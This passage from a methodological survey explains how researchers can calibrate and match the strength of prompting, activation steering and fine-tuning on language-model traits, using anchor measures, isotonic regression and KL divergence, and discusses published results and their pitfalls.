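where the two *z* terms are the lists of logits and *k* is the amplification. This is a form of contrastive decoding. At *k* = 0 the formula gives ordinary prompting, and larger values exaggerate whatever the prompt changed. At *k* = −1 it gives the default prompt, so values between −1 and 0 should weaken a prompt that is too strong, although the published scores cover only zero and above.

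For a choice that takes a single token, the right *k* follows from simple arithmetic. The log-odds of two tokens equal the difference between their logits, so they change in a straight line with *k*:

log-odds at *k* = (log-odds with prompt) + *k* × (log-odds with prompt − log-odds with default).

Suppose the log-odds of gambling are 0.2 with the default prompt and −0.4 with a cautious one, and the target is −0.8. The cautious prompt's effect is −0.6 and the remaining distance is −0.4, so *k* = 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. If a more forceful prompt had overshot to −1.3, its effect would be −1.5, and *k* = −0.33 would bring the log-odds back to about −0.8. Log-odds averaged over many gambles also change linearly with *k*. This doesn't hold for longer answers, because changing one token changes the text that later tokens depend on.

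Large values of *k* can have drastic effects. When Dong and colleagues told Qwen-2.5-14B to answer school mathematics problems as a weak student, it still got 91% right with ordinary prompting, but only 31.5% at *k* = 1 and 11% at *k* = 2. When they told it to answer as a strong student, its accuracy also fell, from 92.5% to 75.5% at *k* = 2. Whole-number steps are therefore too large for matching, and *k* has side effects, like a steering coefficient.

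The results also depend on the contrasting prompt. In a test where a specialised assistant should answer only questions in its field, Llama-3.1-8B accepted 98.9% of suitable questions with ordinary prompting. At *k* = 2, it accepted 43.9% with the default prompt as the contrast and 97.1% with a prompt describing an overly helpful assistant. Researchers therefore have to keep the contrasting prompt fixed and report it. The method also requires access to the logits and about twice the computation, so its results may not apply to users who can only type a prompt.

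### One equation for weight changes and steering

The scale *m* of a weight change and the steering coefficient play similar parts, and in *Why Steering Works*, Xu and colleagues put both into one equation. Much of a language model consists of linear layers, which multiply an incoming activation *h* by a weight matrix *W* and add a fixed vector *b*, the bias. With an intervention, the output becomes

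*h*′ = (*W* + *m*₁Δ*W*)*h* + (*b* + *m*₂Δ*b*).

In steering, Δ*b* is the steering vector, *m*₂ is the steering coefficient and Δ*W* is zero. LoRA changes only the weights, with Δ*W* = *BA*. Local fine-tuning, which trains one part of the network and freezes the rest, can change both the weights and the bias.

| Mechanism | Change in the layer's output | Depends on the input? |
|---|---|---|
| Local fine-tuning | *m*(Δ*W* *h* + Δ*b*) | Yes |
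| LoRA | *m* *BA* *h* | Yes |
| Steering | *m* Δ*b* | No |

The last column shows the main difference. Suppose a weight change increases an activation's first number by 50%. It turns (2, 1) into (3, 1) but leaves (0, 1) unchanged. A steering vector of (1, 0) also turns (2, 1) into (3, 1), but it turns (0, 1) into (1, 1).

The unit of *m* differs between mechanisms. For LoRA, *m* = 1 means everything the model learned in training, while for steering it means one length of whichever vector the researcher built. The equation also doesn't make the mechanisms interchangeable. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that, within one part of a layer, suitable steering can reproduce a weight change only approximately and only when the change is small. The output of that part is *x* + *F*(*x*), where *x* passes through unchanged and *F*(*x*) is what the layer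 computes. Fine-tuning can rescale *F*(*x*) alone, but steering applied after the sum acts on both terms together. The paper also allows steering that varies with the activation, so a single fixed vector is even more limited.

The equation does not cover prompting. A prompt changes *h* at later tokens through attention but leaves *W* and *b* unchanged. Because prompting has no *m* to vary, it can be compared with activation steering and fine-tuning only by its measured effects.

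Xu and colleagues measure those effects on two scales. For each question they take two written answers, one that shows the trait and one that shows its opposite, and compute the probability of each. Preference log-odds are the log-odds of the first answer against the second. Utility log-odds are ln[*u*/(1 − *u*)], where *u* is the sum of the two probabilities, so they fall when probability shifts to other text.

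In the earlier example, the probabilities of the gamble and the certain payment fell from 0.30 and 0.60 to 0.03 and 0.06. Preference did not change, but utility fell from ln(0.90/0.10), or 2.20, to ln(0.09/0.91), or −2.31. Measuring both therefore reveals damage that preference alone would not. Utility is a less convincing measure for long answers, because any two texts are a tiny fraction of all the good ones and a model can lower their utility just by phrasing things differently.

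The experiments covered Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, with questions about psychopathy, power-seeking and ten AxBench concepts. As *m* moved away from zero in either direction, preference log-odds usually changed in a nearly straight line, then bent in a transitional region, and finally flattened. Utility log-odds generally peaked near *m* = 0, declined as the intervention grew and then levelled off. LoRA, local fine-tuning and steering all gave curves with these shapes.

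The straight part is the useful one for a matched comparison because a small change in *m* there changes the trait predictably. In the flat part, very different values of *m* can give almost the same preference, so the strength can't be determined from the anchor measure. If a target fell on the straight part for one mechanism and the flat part for another, the two would be nominally matched, but one would be far more heavily perturbed.

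One could fit a formula to these curves and read any setting off it. Xu and colleagues use a formula that multiplies a straight line by a term that decays as the steered activation moves away from the model's normal range. For most combinations of model, method and dataset, the fit explained more than 95% of the variation in preference. But the formula has nine adjustable numbers, so a close fit to one smooth curve is weak evidence for the explanation behind the formula.

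The harder test was to fit the formula on training questions and predict the results on new ones. The usual measure of fit, *R*², is 1 for perfect predictions and negative when guessing the average would do better. For preference, the average *R*² over the three datasets ranged from 0.53 to 0.88 for steering vectors, from 0.45 to 0.85 for LoRA, and from −3.79 to 0.27 for local fine-tuning. Predictions were worst on the AxBench concepts, which had only eight test questions each. The general shape of the curve seems dependable on these two models, but the exact curve does not transfer reliably from one set of questions to another, especially for weight changes.

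Xu and colleagues also limited these weight changes to one matrix in one layer, whereas LoRA often changes many matrices. A researcher using ordinary LoRA should check the shape before relying on it.

### Putting examples and steering on one scale

Prompting does not appear in the layer equation, but one form of it, giving examples in context, has been measured on the same scale as steering. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) asked models whether they would make various statements, such as one typical of a psychopath. Before each question, the researchers placed up to 128 examples of the assistant answering as that persona would. They also steered the model towards or away from the persona, and recorded the probability of the answer that matched it.

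Their belief-dynamics model treats the model's behaviour as if it were weighing two hypotheses: that it should act as the persona, or that it should not. In this account, steering changes the starting odds and each example adds evidence. The resulting equation is

ln *o* = *a*·*c* + *b* + γ*N*^(1−α).

Here *o* is the probability of the persona's answer divided by the probability of the other answer, *c* is the steering coefficient and *N* is the number of examples. The researchers fit the other four numbers to the data. Of these, *b* is the starting log-odds, *a* is the effect of one unit of steering, and γ sets the strength of the examples. The exponent contains the fourth, α, a number between 0 and 1 that makes each further example count for less than the one before.

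Bigelow and colleagues tried 33 coefficients between −10 and 10, and fitted the equation to 29 of them, probably the 29 that lie between −3 and 3. With 25 example counts, this gave 725 values for each model and persona, each averaged over 100 random sequences of examples. They tested the equation by leaving out a few neighbouring coefficients at a time and predicting the results for those. The average correlation between predicted and measured probabilities was 0.98 across five personas in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.98 in Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.97 in Gemma-2-9B.

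This is good evidence that the two effects add on the log-odds scale. It is weaker evidence that the model holds beliefs, because any explanation that predicts the same sum would fit equally well. A high correlation also doesn't guarantee small errors in the steep middle of the curve, where a matched comparison must be accurate.

To find the coefficient worth a given number of examples, set the two contributions equal and solve for *c*:

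*c* = γ*N*^(1−α) / *a*.

With invented values of *a* = 4, *b* = −3, γ = 0.5 and α = 0.5, the examples add half the square root of *N* to the log-odds. Sixteen examples add 0.5 × 4 = 2, and the equivalent steering coefficient is 2/4 = 0.5. Either intervention alone raises the log-odds from −3 to −1, and the probability of the persona's answer from 5% to 27%. Sixty-four examples add 4, which is equivalent to a coefficient of 1.0, so four times as many examples have the same effect as doubling the coefficient.

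When both interventions are used, their contributions to the log-odds add. A steering coefficient of 0.5 adds 2 units however many examples the prompt contains, but the resulting change in percentage points depends on the number of examples. After 64 examples, it raises the probability from 73% to 95%. The equation also predicts that the persona's answer becomes the more likely one after 36 examples without steering, and after four with a coefficient of 0.5.

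In this case, the first example added to the prompt raises the log-odds by 0.5, a large jump, while the seventeenth raises them by only about 0.06. Changing the number of examples therefore gives finer control over strong traits than weak ones. A researcher who needs a small shift can instead choose the number of examples first, then tune the steering coefficient to match.

The additive rule fails when steering is too strong. In Llama-3.1-8B, it held for coefficients between −3 and 3 on the psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism questions, but only between −1.5 and 1.5 on two sets about nihilism. At larger values, the probability of the persona's answer drifted towards 50%, even after many examples that should have made it nearly certain. With the invented values above, 128 examples correspond to a coefficient of 1.4, just inside both ranges. If the vector were a quarter as effective,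 the formula would give 5.7. At that value the rule no longer holds, and there may be no equivalent coefficient.

The rule also gives no answer when one of the interventions has no effect. Steering had no clear effect in phi-4-mini, so *a* would be close to zero, and the formula would divide by it. Wang and colleagues saw no improvement from up to 40 lottery examples, so γ may be close to zero for some attitudes to risk. *N* also counts only examples, and all of them have to agree with the trait. An instruction such as "be very cautious" has no *N*, so a researcher can place it on this scale only by measuring how far it shifts the log-odds.

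## Matching by an equal shift on an anchor measure

Once each mechanism has a series of settings, the researcher can look for settings at which all three versions of the model get the same score on the anchor measure, the chosen measure of the trait. In the risk-aversion example, the anchor might be a set of gambles, and the outcomes of interest might be investment advice, insurance choices and accuracy on GSM8K. The anchor has to be separate from these outcomes because matching removes any difference between the mechanisms on the anchor.

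### Fitting a curve and reading it backwards

The procedure runs like this:

1. Split the anchor questions into a calibration set and a test set.
2. Measure the anchor score on the calibration questions at a series of strengths, including zero.
3. Fit a curve that never falls as strength increases.
4. Start from the target score and read the strength off the curve.
5. Freeze that setting.
6. Measure the score again on the test questions, and report what each mechanism achieved.

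Step 3 is necessary because the measurements are noisy. A curve drawn straight through them may dip where the true effect is rising, and one score can then correspond to several strengths. Isotonic regression removes the dips. Given measured scores *y*₁ to *yₙ* in order of strength, it finds the fitted scores *f*₁ ≤ *f*₂ ≤ … ≤ *fₙ* that minimise Σ(*yᵢ* − *fᵢ*)². Whenever a score is lower than the one before it, the program replaces both with their average, and repeats this until no dips remain. The method assumes that more strength never produces less of the trait, but it doesn't assume an S-shape or any other particular shape for the curve. *Centered Isotonic Regression* (2017) develops a version for medical dose–response studies.

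Suppose a judge scores risk aversion from 0 to 100, and a sweep of steering coefficients gives these invented results:

| Steering coefficient | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured score | 12 | 20 | 38 | 34 | 58 | 71 |
| Fitted score | 12 | 20 | 36 | 36 | 58 | 71 |

The only dip is from 38 to 34, so both become 36. A target of 50 lies between the fitted scores at 1.5 and 2.0, and a straight line between those two points gives

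*c* = 1.5 + 0.5 × (50 − 36)/(58 − 36) ≈ 1.82.

For a target of 36, every coefficient from 1.0 to 1.5 fits equally well, and the smallest is the natural choice. A target of 80 is above the whole curve, so the researcher should report it as unreachable instead of guessing what a coefficient of 3 would do.

Isotonic regression can mislead if the sweep continues past the point where the model's output becomes garbled. Suppose a coefficient of 3.0 gave a score of 40 for this reason. The regression would treat the fall from 71 to 40 as noise and average both scores with the 58 before them. The last three fitted scores would all be about 56, so a target of 70 would seem unreachable even though a coefficient of 2.5 had reached it. The researcher should therefore find the strength at which the output becomes garbled and end the sweep there before fitting.

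### Points, log-odds and standard deviations

An "equal shift" can mean an equal change in points on the anchor's own scale, in log-odds or in standard deviations. If all three mechanisms start from the same model and the anchor gives a single average score, the choice of scale makes no difference. For example, three versions of the model that each raise the rate of safe choices from 50% to 58% have shifted equally on any of these scales.

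The choice does matter when the baselines differ, as they do between models and between traits. Here are two shifts of 8 percentage points, one from the middle of the scale and one near the ceiling:

| Rate of safe choices | Shift in points | Shift in log-odds | Shift in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 58% | 8 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 90% to 98% | 8 | 1.69 | 0.27 |

The standard deviation here is that of a single yes-or-no choice, √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is 0.5 at a rate of 50% and 0.3 at 90%. The two shifts are equal in percentage points, but the one at 90% is 1.7 times as large in standard deviations and more than five times as large in log-odds. The same problem exists near a floor, where a model almost never makes the safe choice.

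For choices between two options, log-odds are the best-supported unit for measuring the shift. Bigelow and colleagues found that the effect of moderate steering on log-odds hardly depends on the starting probability. If the shift were matched in percentage points, the same steering would look weak wherever the probability is already close to 100%.

Even with a single baseline, two interventions can match in probability but not in log-odds if the researcher converts each question to log-odds before averaging. Suppose the original model has a 50% probability of making the safe choice on each of two gambles. One intervention raises that probability to 75% on both. Another raises it to 51% on the first gamble and 99% on the second. Both interventions average 75%, but the mean shift in log-odds is 1.10 for the first intervention and 2.32 for the second.

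Log-odds have drawbacks too. If the researcher can only count sampled answers, ten safe choices out of ten give infinite log-odds. A judge's score from 0 to 100 isn't a probability, so points suit it better. Standardised shifts are mainly useful for comparing anchors with different scales, such as a five-point questionnaire and a 100-point judge score. The divisor should be the standard deviation of the original model's scores for every mechanism. Otherwise an intervention that makes answers more alike would shrink its own divisor and inflate its standardised shift. The simplest precaution on any scale is to choose a target well away from both ends.

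### Persona Dosing

*Persona Dosing* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) carried out the full calibration procedure, but only for activation steering. It covered three models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B) and seven traits (evil, sycophancy, hallucination, optimism, impoliteness, humour and apathy).

Their method moves the activation with a small trained network rather than a fixed vector. The network takes in a description of the trait and moves the activation in three steps, each equal to *T*/3 times a velocity that the network computes from the current activation. *T*, which they call flow time, sets the strength. Like a steering coefficient, a given *T* does not correspond to a fixed amount of behaviour. Calibrating to a sycophancy score of 40 gave a *T* of 0.38 in Llama, 1.11 in Qwen and 0.30 in Gemma.

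Each trait had ten calibration questions and ten test questions. Jin and colleagues tried 13 flow times from 0 to 3, generated ten answers per question at each, and had GPT-4.1-mini score every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait. They then fitted the curves by isotonic regression, read off the settings for targets of 20, 40, 60 and 80, and fixed these settings before generating any test answers.

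Seven traits and four targets make 28 requests per model. The fitted curves covered 22 of these in Llama, 20 in Qwen and 14 in Gemma. On the test questions, the average score missed the target by a mean of 6.1 points in Llama, 6.2 in Qwen and 4.7 in Gemma. Gemma's smaller error is averaged over fewer requests, so it isn't evidence that Gemma is easier to control.

Some individual misses were much larger. In Qwen, a request for 80 on hallucination produced 61. In Llama, requests for 20 and 40 on the same trait produced 38 and 46, so two settings meant to be 20 points apart were only 8 apart.

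The sycophancy results show how such errors affect a match:

| Requested score | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.3 | 12.9 | unreachable |
| 40 | 27.6 | 37.1 | 33.0 |
| 60 | 65.4 | 56.3 | 58.0 |
| 80 | 80.8 | 80.5 | 82.9 |

In a matched comparison, the gap between versions matters more than their distance from the target. At a target of 20, Llama and Qwen missed by 10.7 and 7.1 points in the same direction, so they ended up only 3.6 points apart. At 40, they ended up 9.5 points apart. All the scores at the two lower targets were too low, which suggests that the test questions drew out mild sycophancy less readily than the calibration questions did. Such an error does little harm if it affects all versions equally. The table compares models, and nobody has published an equivalent table for prompting, steering and fine-tuning in one model.

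A calibration curve is valid only for the exact system it was measured on. When Jin and colleagues trained the Qwen steering network further, the flow time for a sycophancy score of 60 fell from 1.49 to 0.87, even though the Qwen model itself stayed the same. On three traits, they also compared the retrained network with an ordinary mean-difference vector calibrated on the same model. The vector's curve covered 9 of 12 targets with a mean error of 8.2, and the retrained network's covered 11 with a mean error of 6.2. These errors are averages over different sets of targets, so they don't show which method is more accurate. A fair test would use only the targets that both methods can reach. Jin and colleagues did this for 17 targets in Llama, and scores from three other judge models showed no clear difference in accuracy.

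### Extending the procedure to prompts and fine-tuned models

In fine-tuning, the scale of the weight change can take the place of flow time. It is continuous, so a researcher can interpolate between measured values as Jin and colleagues did. With their 13 settings, ten questions and ten answers per question, each calibration curve takes 1,300 generated answers. Their follow-up tests used three answers per question, which cuts the number to 390. Checkpoints need the same measurements, but the researcher can't interpolate between them, because the matching step may be 317 when only steps 300 and 350 were saved.

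Prompts are harder to calibrate because isotonic regression needs the settings in order of strength before anyone sees the scores. Adverbs provide a presumed order. Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, asked models to pretend to feel an emotion that was "very little", "little", "intense" or "very intense". The models' writing showed about the same amount of emotion in all four cases. When the curve is this flat, researchers have few distinct levels to choose from, however many wordings they try.

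The more practical approach is to pick one prompt, measure its anchor score, and tune steering and fine-tuning to reach that score. Sorting the prompts by measured score doesn't solve the problem, because the sorting itself forces the fitted curve to rise. Some prompts would also owe their places to luck with the calibration questions, and their scores would change on new ones. Where the logits are available, the researcher can amplify the prompt's effect by a continuous amount and calibrate all three mechanisms in the same way.

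The target must also lie in the range that all three methods can reach. If the prompts cover scores from 30 to 85, steering covers 10 to 70 and fine-tuning covers 15 to 90, a matched comparison is possible only between 30 and 70. At 85, only prompting and fine-tuning could be compared.

### Why some targets are out of reach

A model's baseline often sets one end of the reachable range. In Persona Dosing, optimism had only one reachable target in each model. No hallucination target was reachable in Gemma, probably because the unmodified model already scored above 80 on those questions. Jin and colleagues used only positive strengths, so they couldn't lower a trait below its baseline. A researcher who needs scores below the baseline has to include negative coefficients for steering, training examples of the opposite behaviour for fine-tuning, and prompts that discourage the trait.

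In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) measured how common this problem is. They steered Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b towards 53 traits at coefficients from 0 to 2.5 and classified each trait by its scores. A trait was "natural" if it started at 70 or more out of 100 and gained at most 10 points, and "steerable" if it started lower and gained at least 10. It was "intractable" if it started low and barely moved, or if the researchers couldn't build a usable vector.

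In Qwen, 28 traits were steerable, 24 were natural and one was intractable. In gpt-oss-20b, 18 were steerable, 29 were natural and five were intractable. The remaining trait, evil, had no vector because the model refused to write the examples for one. All nine traits related to working as an agent, such as being resourceful or goal-oriented, were natural in both models. There would be almost no room to match upward shifts on these traits, although negative coefficients might make the lower part of the scale usable. The cut-offs of 70 and 10 are arbitrary, and Zeng and colleagues describe the categories as coarse.

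The range of shifts that steering can reach also depends on the steering method. Among settings that kept Llama's text coherent, the mean-difference vector in Persona Dosing reached an impoliteness score of only 1.4, while the trained network reached 72.3. So if one steering method can't match the prompt on impoliteness, another still might. When a mechanism can't reach the target, the researcher can choose a lower target, but shouldn't compare that mechanism at its maximum with the others at the original target.

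### When the match depends on the anchor

Three versions of a model calibrated to be equal on one measure of a trait can still differ on another. Banayeeanzade and colleagues provide the best evidence, because they applied prompting, steering and fine-tuning to the same models and measured the results in several ways. They didn't try to match the methods, but some of their results for emotions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct happen to be nearly equal on one measure. Emotions don't last as traits do, but the same reasoning applies to both.

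In one group of tests, the model described its feelings, recalled an invented memory or completed an ambiguous story, and GPT-4o labelled the emotion in the text. In another, the model chose its current emotion from a list. The table shows how often each intervention produced the intended emotion:

| Intervention | Generated text | Choice from a list |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt without examples | 74.6% | 100% |
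| Mean-difference steering at two middle layers | 74.6% | 98.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 2,048 steps | 73.5% | 46.7% |
| Steering at all layers, coefficient 0.55 | 72.7% | 1.7% |

These four interventions are almost perfectly matched when generated text is the anchor. When the list is the anchor, the fine-tuned model seems to have less than half the prompted model's strength, and steering at all layers seems to do nothing. A researcher who strengthened both until they matched the prompt on the list would probably get writing far more emotional than the prompted model's.

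The ranking of the methods can also change. At a coefficient of 0.80, steering at all layers produced the intended emotion in 92.4% of generated texts, compared with 87.3% for the best prompt. On the list, steering scored 33.8% and the prompt scored 100%. The higher coefficient also badly damaged the text, lowering fluency to 2.4 out of 5.

The personality tests gave a similar picture. Banayeeanzade and colleagues steered models towards and away from extraversion, with each method at the widest range it could cover without harming text quality. They used three measures:

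- a questionnaire on which the model rates how accurately statements describe it;
- everyday situations to which the model responds in a sentence, with GPT-4o rating the trait from 1 to 5;
- short essays, which a trained classifier scores for the trait.

Fine-tuning did well on the questionnaire but poorly on the situations and essays. Steering at a few middle layers equalled or beat the best prompt on the situations and essays. Steering at all layers did worse on the questionnaire. Prompts with examples produced a wide gap between extraverted and introverted essays, but nearly every answer to the situations scored 5 out of 5.

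The essay results deserve the least weight, because the classifier chose correctly between two labels for only 61% of human essays. The uniform scores of 5, the top of the scale, are a more serious problem for matching. They don't show how much stronger a prompt is than it needs to be to score 5, so a steering vector tuned to the same score could still differ greatly from the prompt in strength.

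The anchor should therefore resemble the outcomes in format, using other decisions when the outcomes are decisions and other writing when they are written advice. A second anchor in a different format is a useful check. If prompting has larger side effects when the researcher matches on gambles, but steering has larger side effects when the researcher matches on written advice, neither result supports a general claim about the mechanisms.

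### Self-reports as anchors

Questionnaires can be poor anchors, even though they are easy to run and score, because a prompt can raise the score by supplying the answers without changing much else. In the emotion tests, the prompt told the model to pretend to feel an emotion such as anger, and the model then had to pick its emotion from a list that included that one. A score of 100% shows that the model followed the instruction, which is weak evidence about its other behaviour.

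Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested this directly on 12 instruction-tuned models in *The Personality Illusion*. They prompted the models with an agreeable persona, then measured agreeableness with a standard questionnaire and sycophancy with a behavioural task. The task tested whether a model changed its answer to a moral dilemma when it saw the dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion.

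They then checked how well each measurement could identify which models had the persona. When self-reported agreeableness was one standard deviation higher, the odds that a model had the persona were about 52 times as high. For sycophancy, they were 1.03 times as high, which is indistinguishable from no relation. Another persona, high in self-control, raised self-reported self-control but had no reliable effect on risk-taking in a card game designed to measure it. Across three ways of writing the personas, the effects on behaviour were weak and inconsistent.

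Matching on such a questionnaire would bias the comparison. Suppose a prompt and a steering vector raise self-reported caution equally, but the prompt changes only the questionnaire answers while the vector also changes decisions. The researcher would conclude that steering affects decisions more than prompting does at equal trait strength, when the prompt had actually produced less caution.

The questionnaires may have been part of the problem, because they covered broad traits, which predict specific behaviour poorly even in humans. In a follow-up, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models about their intentions and attitudes in a specific task, such as whether they intended to flip cards carefully in the card game. They correlated the answers with behaviour across many prompt variants and sampling settings. The broad questionnaire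 predicted almost nothing, but when the task-specific questions were in the same conversation as the task, the correlation was 0.22 for the card game, 0.47 for sycophancy and 0.67 for honesty.

This relation arose partly because the model's own answers were visible during the task. When the researchers moved the task to a separate conversation, the correlation for sycophancy fell from 0.47 to −0.07. For honesty, measured by how well the model's confidence matched its accuracy, it fell only to 0.53. Only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive relation overall. Persona prompts made the self-reports more consistent between conversations, but they didn't restore the link to behaviour in any model that had lost it.

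*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) replaced the human questionnaire with 300 items about behaviour typical of language models, such as refusing too often or adding disclaimers. The models' self-reports still had an average correlation of only 0.09 with human ratings of their answers. Items that asked directly about a tendency and items that described a scenario also ranked the models in unrelated orders. These results give little reason to trust a questionnaire as the only anchor, although the study compared the default behaviour of different models and doesn't show what happens when an intervention changes one model.

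The best reply to the objection about prompts is to anchor on behaviour in a fresh conversation, with questions whose answers don't appear in the prompt. For risk aversion, a prompt that says "prefer certain payments to gambles" nearly states the answer to every anchor question. "You are a cautious person" is better, although it can still affect gambles more than other decisions. The objection also applies to fine-tuning, which did well on the questionnaire in the extraversion tests but poorly elsewhere.

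### Equal averages with unequal spread

Two versions of a model can have the same average anchor score but behave differently on individual questions. Suppose a steered model makes the safe choice 60% of the time on each of ten gambles, while a prompted model always makes it on six and never on the other four. Both average 60%. An outcome that appears only when the trait is strong, such as an adviser rejecting every investment in shares, may be common in the prompted model and absent from the steered one.

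Examples in Persona Dosing show how far single answers can be from the average. After further training of the steering network for Llama, the settings for sycophancy targets of 20, 40, 60 and 80 gave test averages of 10, 38, 61 and 78. Sample answers to a question about smartphones and boredom scored 15, 83, 86 and 84 at those settings, so nearly all of the rise came between the first two. Jin and colleagues chose the examples for readability, so the examples don't show how common such jumps are. But *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2025) cites an evaluation in which the effects of steering varied widely between inputs and some vectors pushed a concept in the wrong direction.

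Matching on the average is still useful, because an unequal spread is a real property of a mechanism that the researcher may want to know about. The researcher should report the spread, and can give the standard deviation across questions and the share of questions that moved in the wrong direction alongside the averages. The researcher can also check whether the outcomes differ most where the anchor scores do. If the prompted adviser rejects shares only on questions like the six gambles it always declines, the spread is a likely explanation for the difference.

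### When a judge model scores style

Anchors based on generated text usually need another language model to score them, and its scores may reflect style more than the trait. Contreras found that judge models' ratings of verbosity, meaning unnecessary elaboration, had a correlation of 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. If length affects a judge's ratings of caution in the same way, a fine-tuned model that has learned to write long warnings could score the same as a prompted model that makes safer recommendations.

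Sycophancy has a similar problem. The trait description in Persona Dosing includes flattery, insincere praise and eager agreement. Opening with praise for the user's question can therefore raise the score legitimately, but that doesn't show that the model will abandon a correct answer when the user objects. Two versions with equal sycophancy scores could differ greatly in how often they abandon correct answers if one mostly flatters and the other mostly gives in.

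Adding more judge models helps only if their biases differ. Contreras found that self-reports on responsiveness, a broad factor covering how well a model adapts to and engages with the user, correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with human ratings. Controlling for length and formatting didn't remove the correlation with the judges' ratings. Three judges that agree may therefore share the same mistake. The difference between the two correlations was only just statistically significant, so this is a reason for caution more than an established bias.

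Human ratings of a sample are a better check. Banayeeanzade and colleagues had five people each compare 200 pairs of texts for emotional expression and fluency. The raters ranked the methods in nearly the same order as GPT-4o but found smaller differences. They were the researchers themselves, and they agreed with each other only moderately. Some traits allow an anchor that needs no judge, which avoids the problem. For example, researchers can measure a model's probability of taking a gamble directly, and a program can record whether the model changes a correct answer after a user disagrees.

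## Matching by equal KL divergence

KL divergence measures how far a version's output probabilities have moved from the original model's, so researchers can match versions on it without measuring the trait. The matching therefore doesn't depend on a judge model, which may score style instead of the trait, or on a questionnaire, which may not predict behaviour well. Researchers can then compare how much of the trait each version shows at the same KL.

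### What KL divergence measures

If *p* and *q* are two sets of probabilities for the same options, then

KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*(*y*) ln[*p*(*y*)/*q*(*y*)],

where the sum runs over every option *y*. The result is zero if the two sets are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

Suppose the original model assigns a probability of 50% each to choosing a guaranteed payment and a gamble, and an intervention changes these to 70% and 30%. With the original model first, the KL divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.3), or 0.087 nats. With the changed model first, it is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.5), or 0.082 nats. For a language model, the options are all the tokens that could come next, so the sum has many thousands of terms.

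*Compared to What?* (2026), which compares ways to measure the effect of changing a prompt, points out that KL measures the size of a change but not its direction. In the example, moving to 30% and 70% instead would also give a KL of 0.087 nats. A cautious model and a reckless one can therefore have exactly the same KL, so the researcher still needs to measure the trait separately.

### Choices to report with a KL value

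The order of the two models matters little in the example above, but it can matter a great deal when an intervention makes a rare token common. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the intervention raises the probability of one from 1% to 50%. The divergence is 0.64 nats with the original model first and 1.61 nats with the changed model first. The divergence gives more weight to tokens that the intervention suppresses when the original model comes first, and to tokens that it introduces when the changed model does.

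KL per token is also very different from KL per response. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang et al., 2026) uses the chain rule of probability to show that the KL of a response is the sum of the expected KL at each token. An average of 0.05 nats per token therefore adds up to 10 nats over a 200-token response.

For that sum to be exact, the text must be generated by the model named first. *Features as Rewards* (2026) follows this rule when it compares a model before and after training. It puts the original model first on the original model's responses and the trained model first on the trained model's. Many researchers instead use teacher forcing, which feeds one fixed text to every version of the model and records the probabilities at each position, regardless of what the model would have generated. This keeps the comparison on identical text, but it misses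 how small differences build up when a changed model continues from its own output.

KL divergence is harder to compute for whole responses, because nobody can sum over every possible response. The usual method is to sample responses from the first model and average the logarithm of the probability ratio. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, explain that these estimates are noisy and can even be negative, although the true value can't be. In the two-option example with the changed model first, a single sample gives ln(0.7/0.5), or 0.34, with probability 70%, and ln(0.3/0.5), or −0.51, with probability 30%. The average is the correct 0.082, but no single sample is close to it. Amini and colleagues also sample the text, but they compute the KL divergence exactly at each token by summing over the vocabulary. Their estimator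 has the same average as the usual one and never has a higher variance.

The number of tokens averaged can change which mechanism seems stronger, because a prompt's influence may fade as the response gets longer. *Production and Perception in LLMs* (2026) models the gap between token probabilities under different prompts as decaying exponentially towards a lasting minimum, though it measures absolute differences instead of KL. Suppose a prompt's KL starts at 0.20 nats and loses 10% of its distance from a minimum of 0.02 with each token, while steering's KL stays at 0.05. The prompt averages 0.14 nats over the first ten tokens, almost three times as much as steering, but only 0.04 over the first hundred, which is less than steering.

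Finally, the researcher has to choose whether to measure KL on neutral text or on text related to the trait. On neutral text, such as encyclopaedia sentences, KL measures side effects, which is the off-target KL that most matching protocols need. On trait-related text, it also counts the change the researcher wants. If a model splits nearly all its probability between a gamble and a certain payment, equal KL almost fixes the size of the shift between them, so matching on that text would largely repeat the anchor match.

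A complete description might read: "mean KL(original ‖ changed) of 0.05 nats per token, over the first 50 tokens of the original model's answers to 200 neutral questions".

### Steered, fine-tuned and prompted models

For a steered model, the researcher runs each text twice, once with the chosen steering coefficient and once with a coefficient of zero, and compares the probabilities at every position. For a fine-tuned model, the two runs use the original and the trained weights. With LoRA, this only requires switching the added matrices off and on.

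A prompt doesn't change the weights, so the two runs differ in the text before the scored tokens. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) presents the same text as a message from different roles in a conversation and compares the predictions only at shared positions. It also removes control tokens, such as those marking the end of a turn, and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. A researcher could compare a cautious system prompt with a default one in the same way. Amini and colleagues note that interpretability researchers already use KL to measure how a prompt affects a model.

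Any change in the preceding text alters the predictions a little, even if it has nothing to do with the trait. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* checks for this by changing one ordinary word in a framing sentence, such as "hospital" to "school". The same check would work for traits. The KL between two system prompts unrelated to risk shows how much of a cautious prompt's KL comes from different wording alone. The reference version should also have a default system prompt, because otherwise the KL would include the effect of having any system prompt at all.

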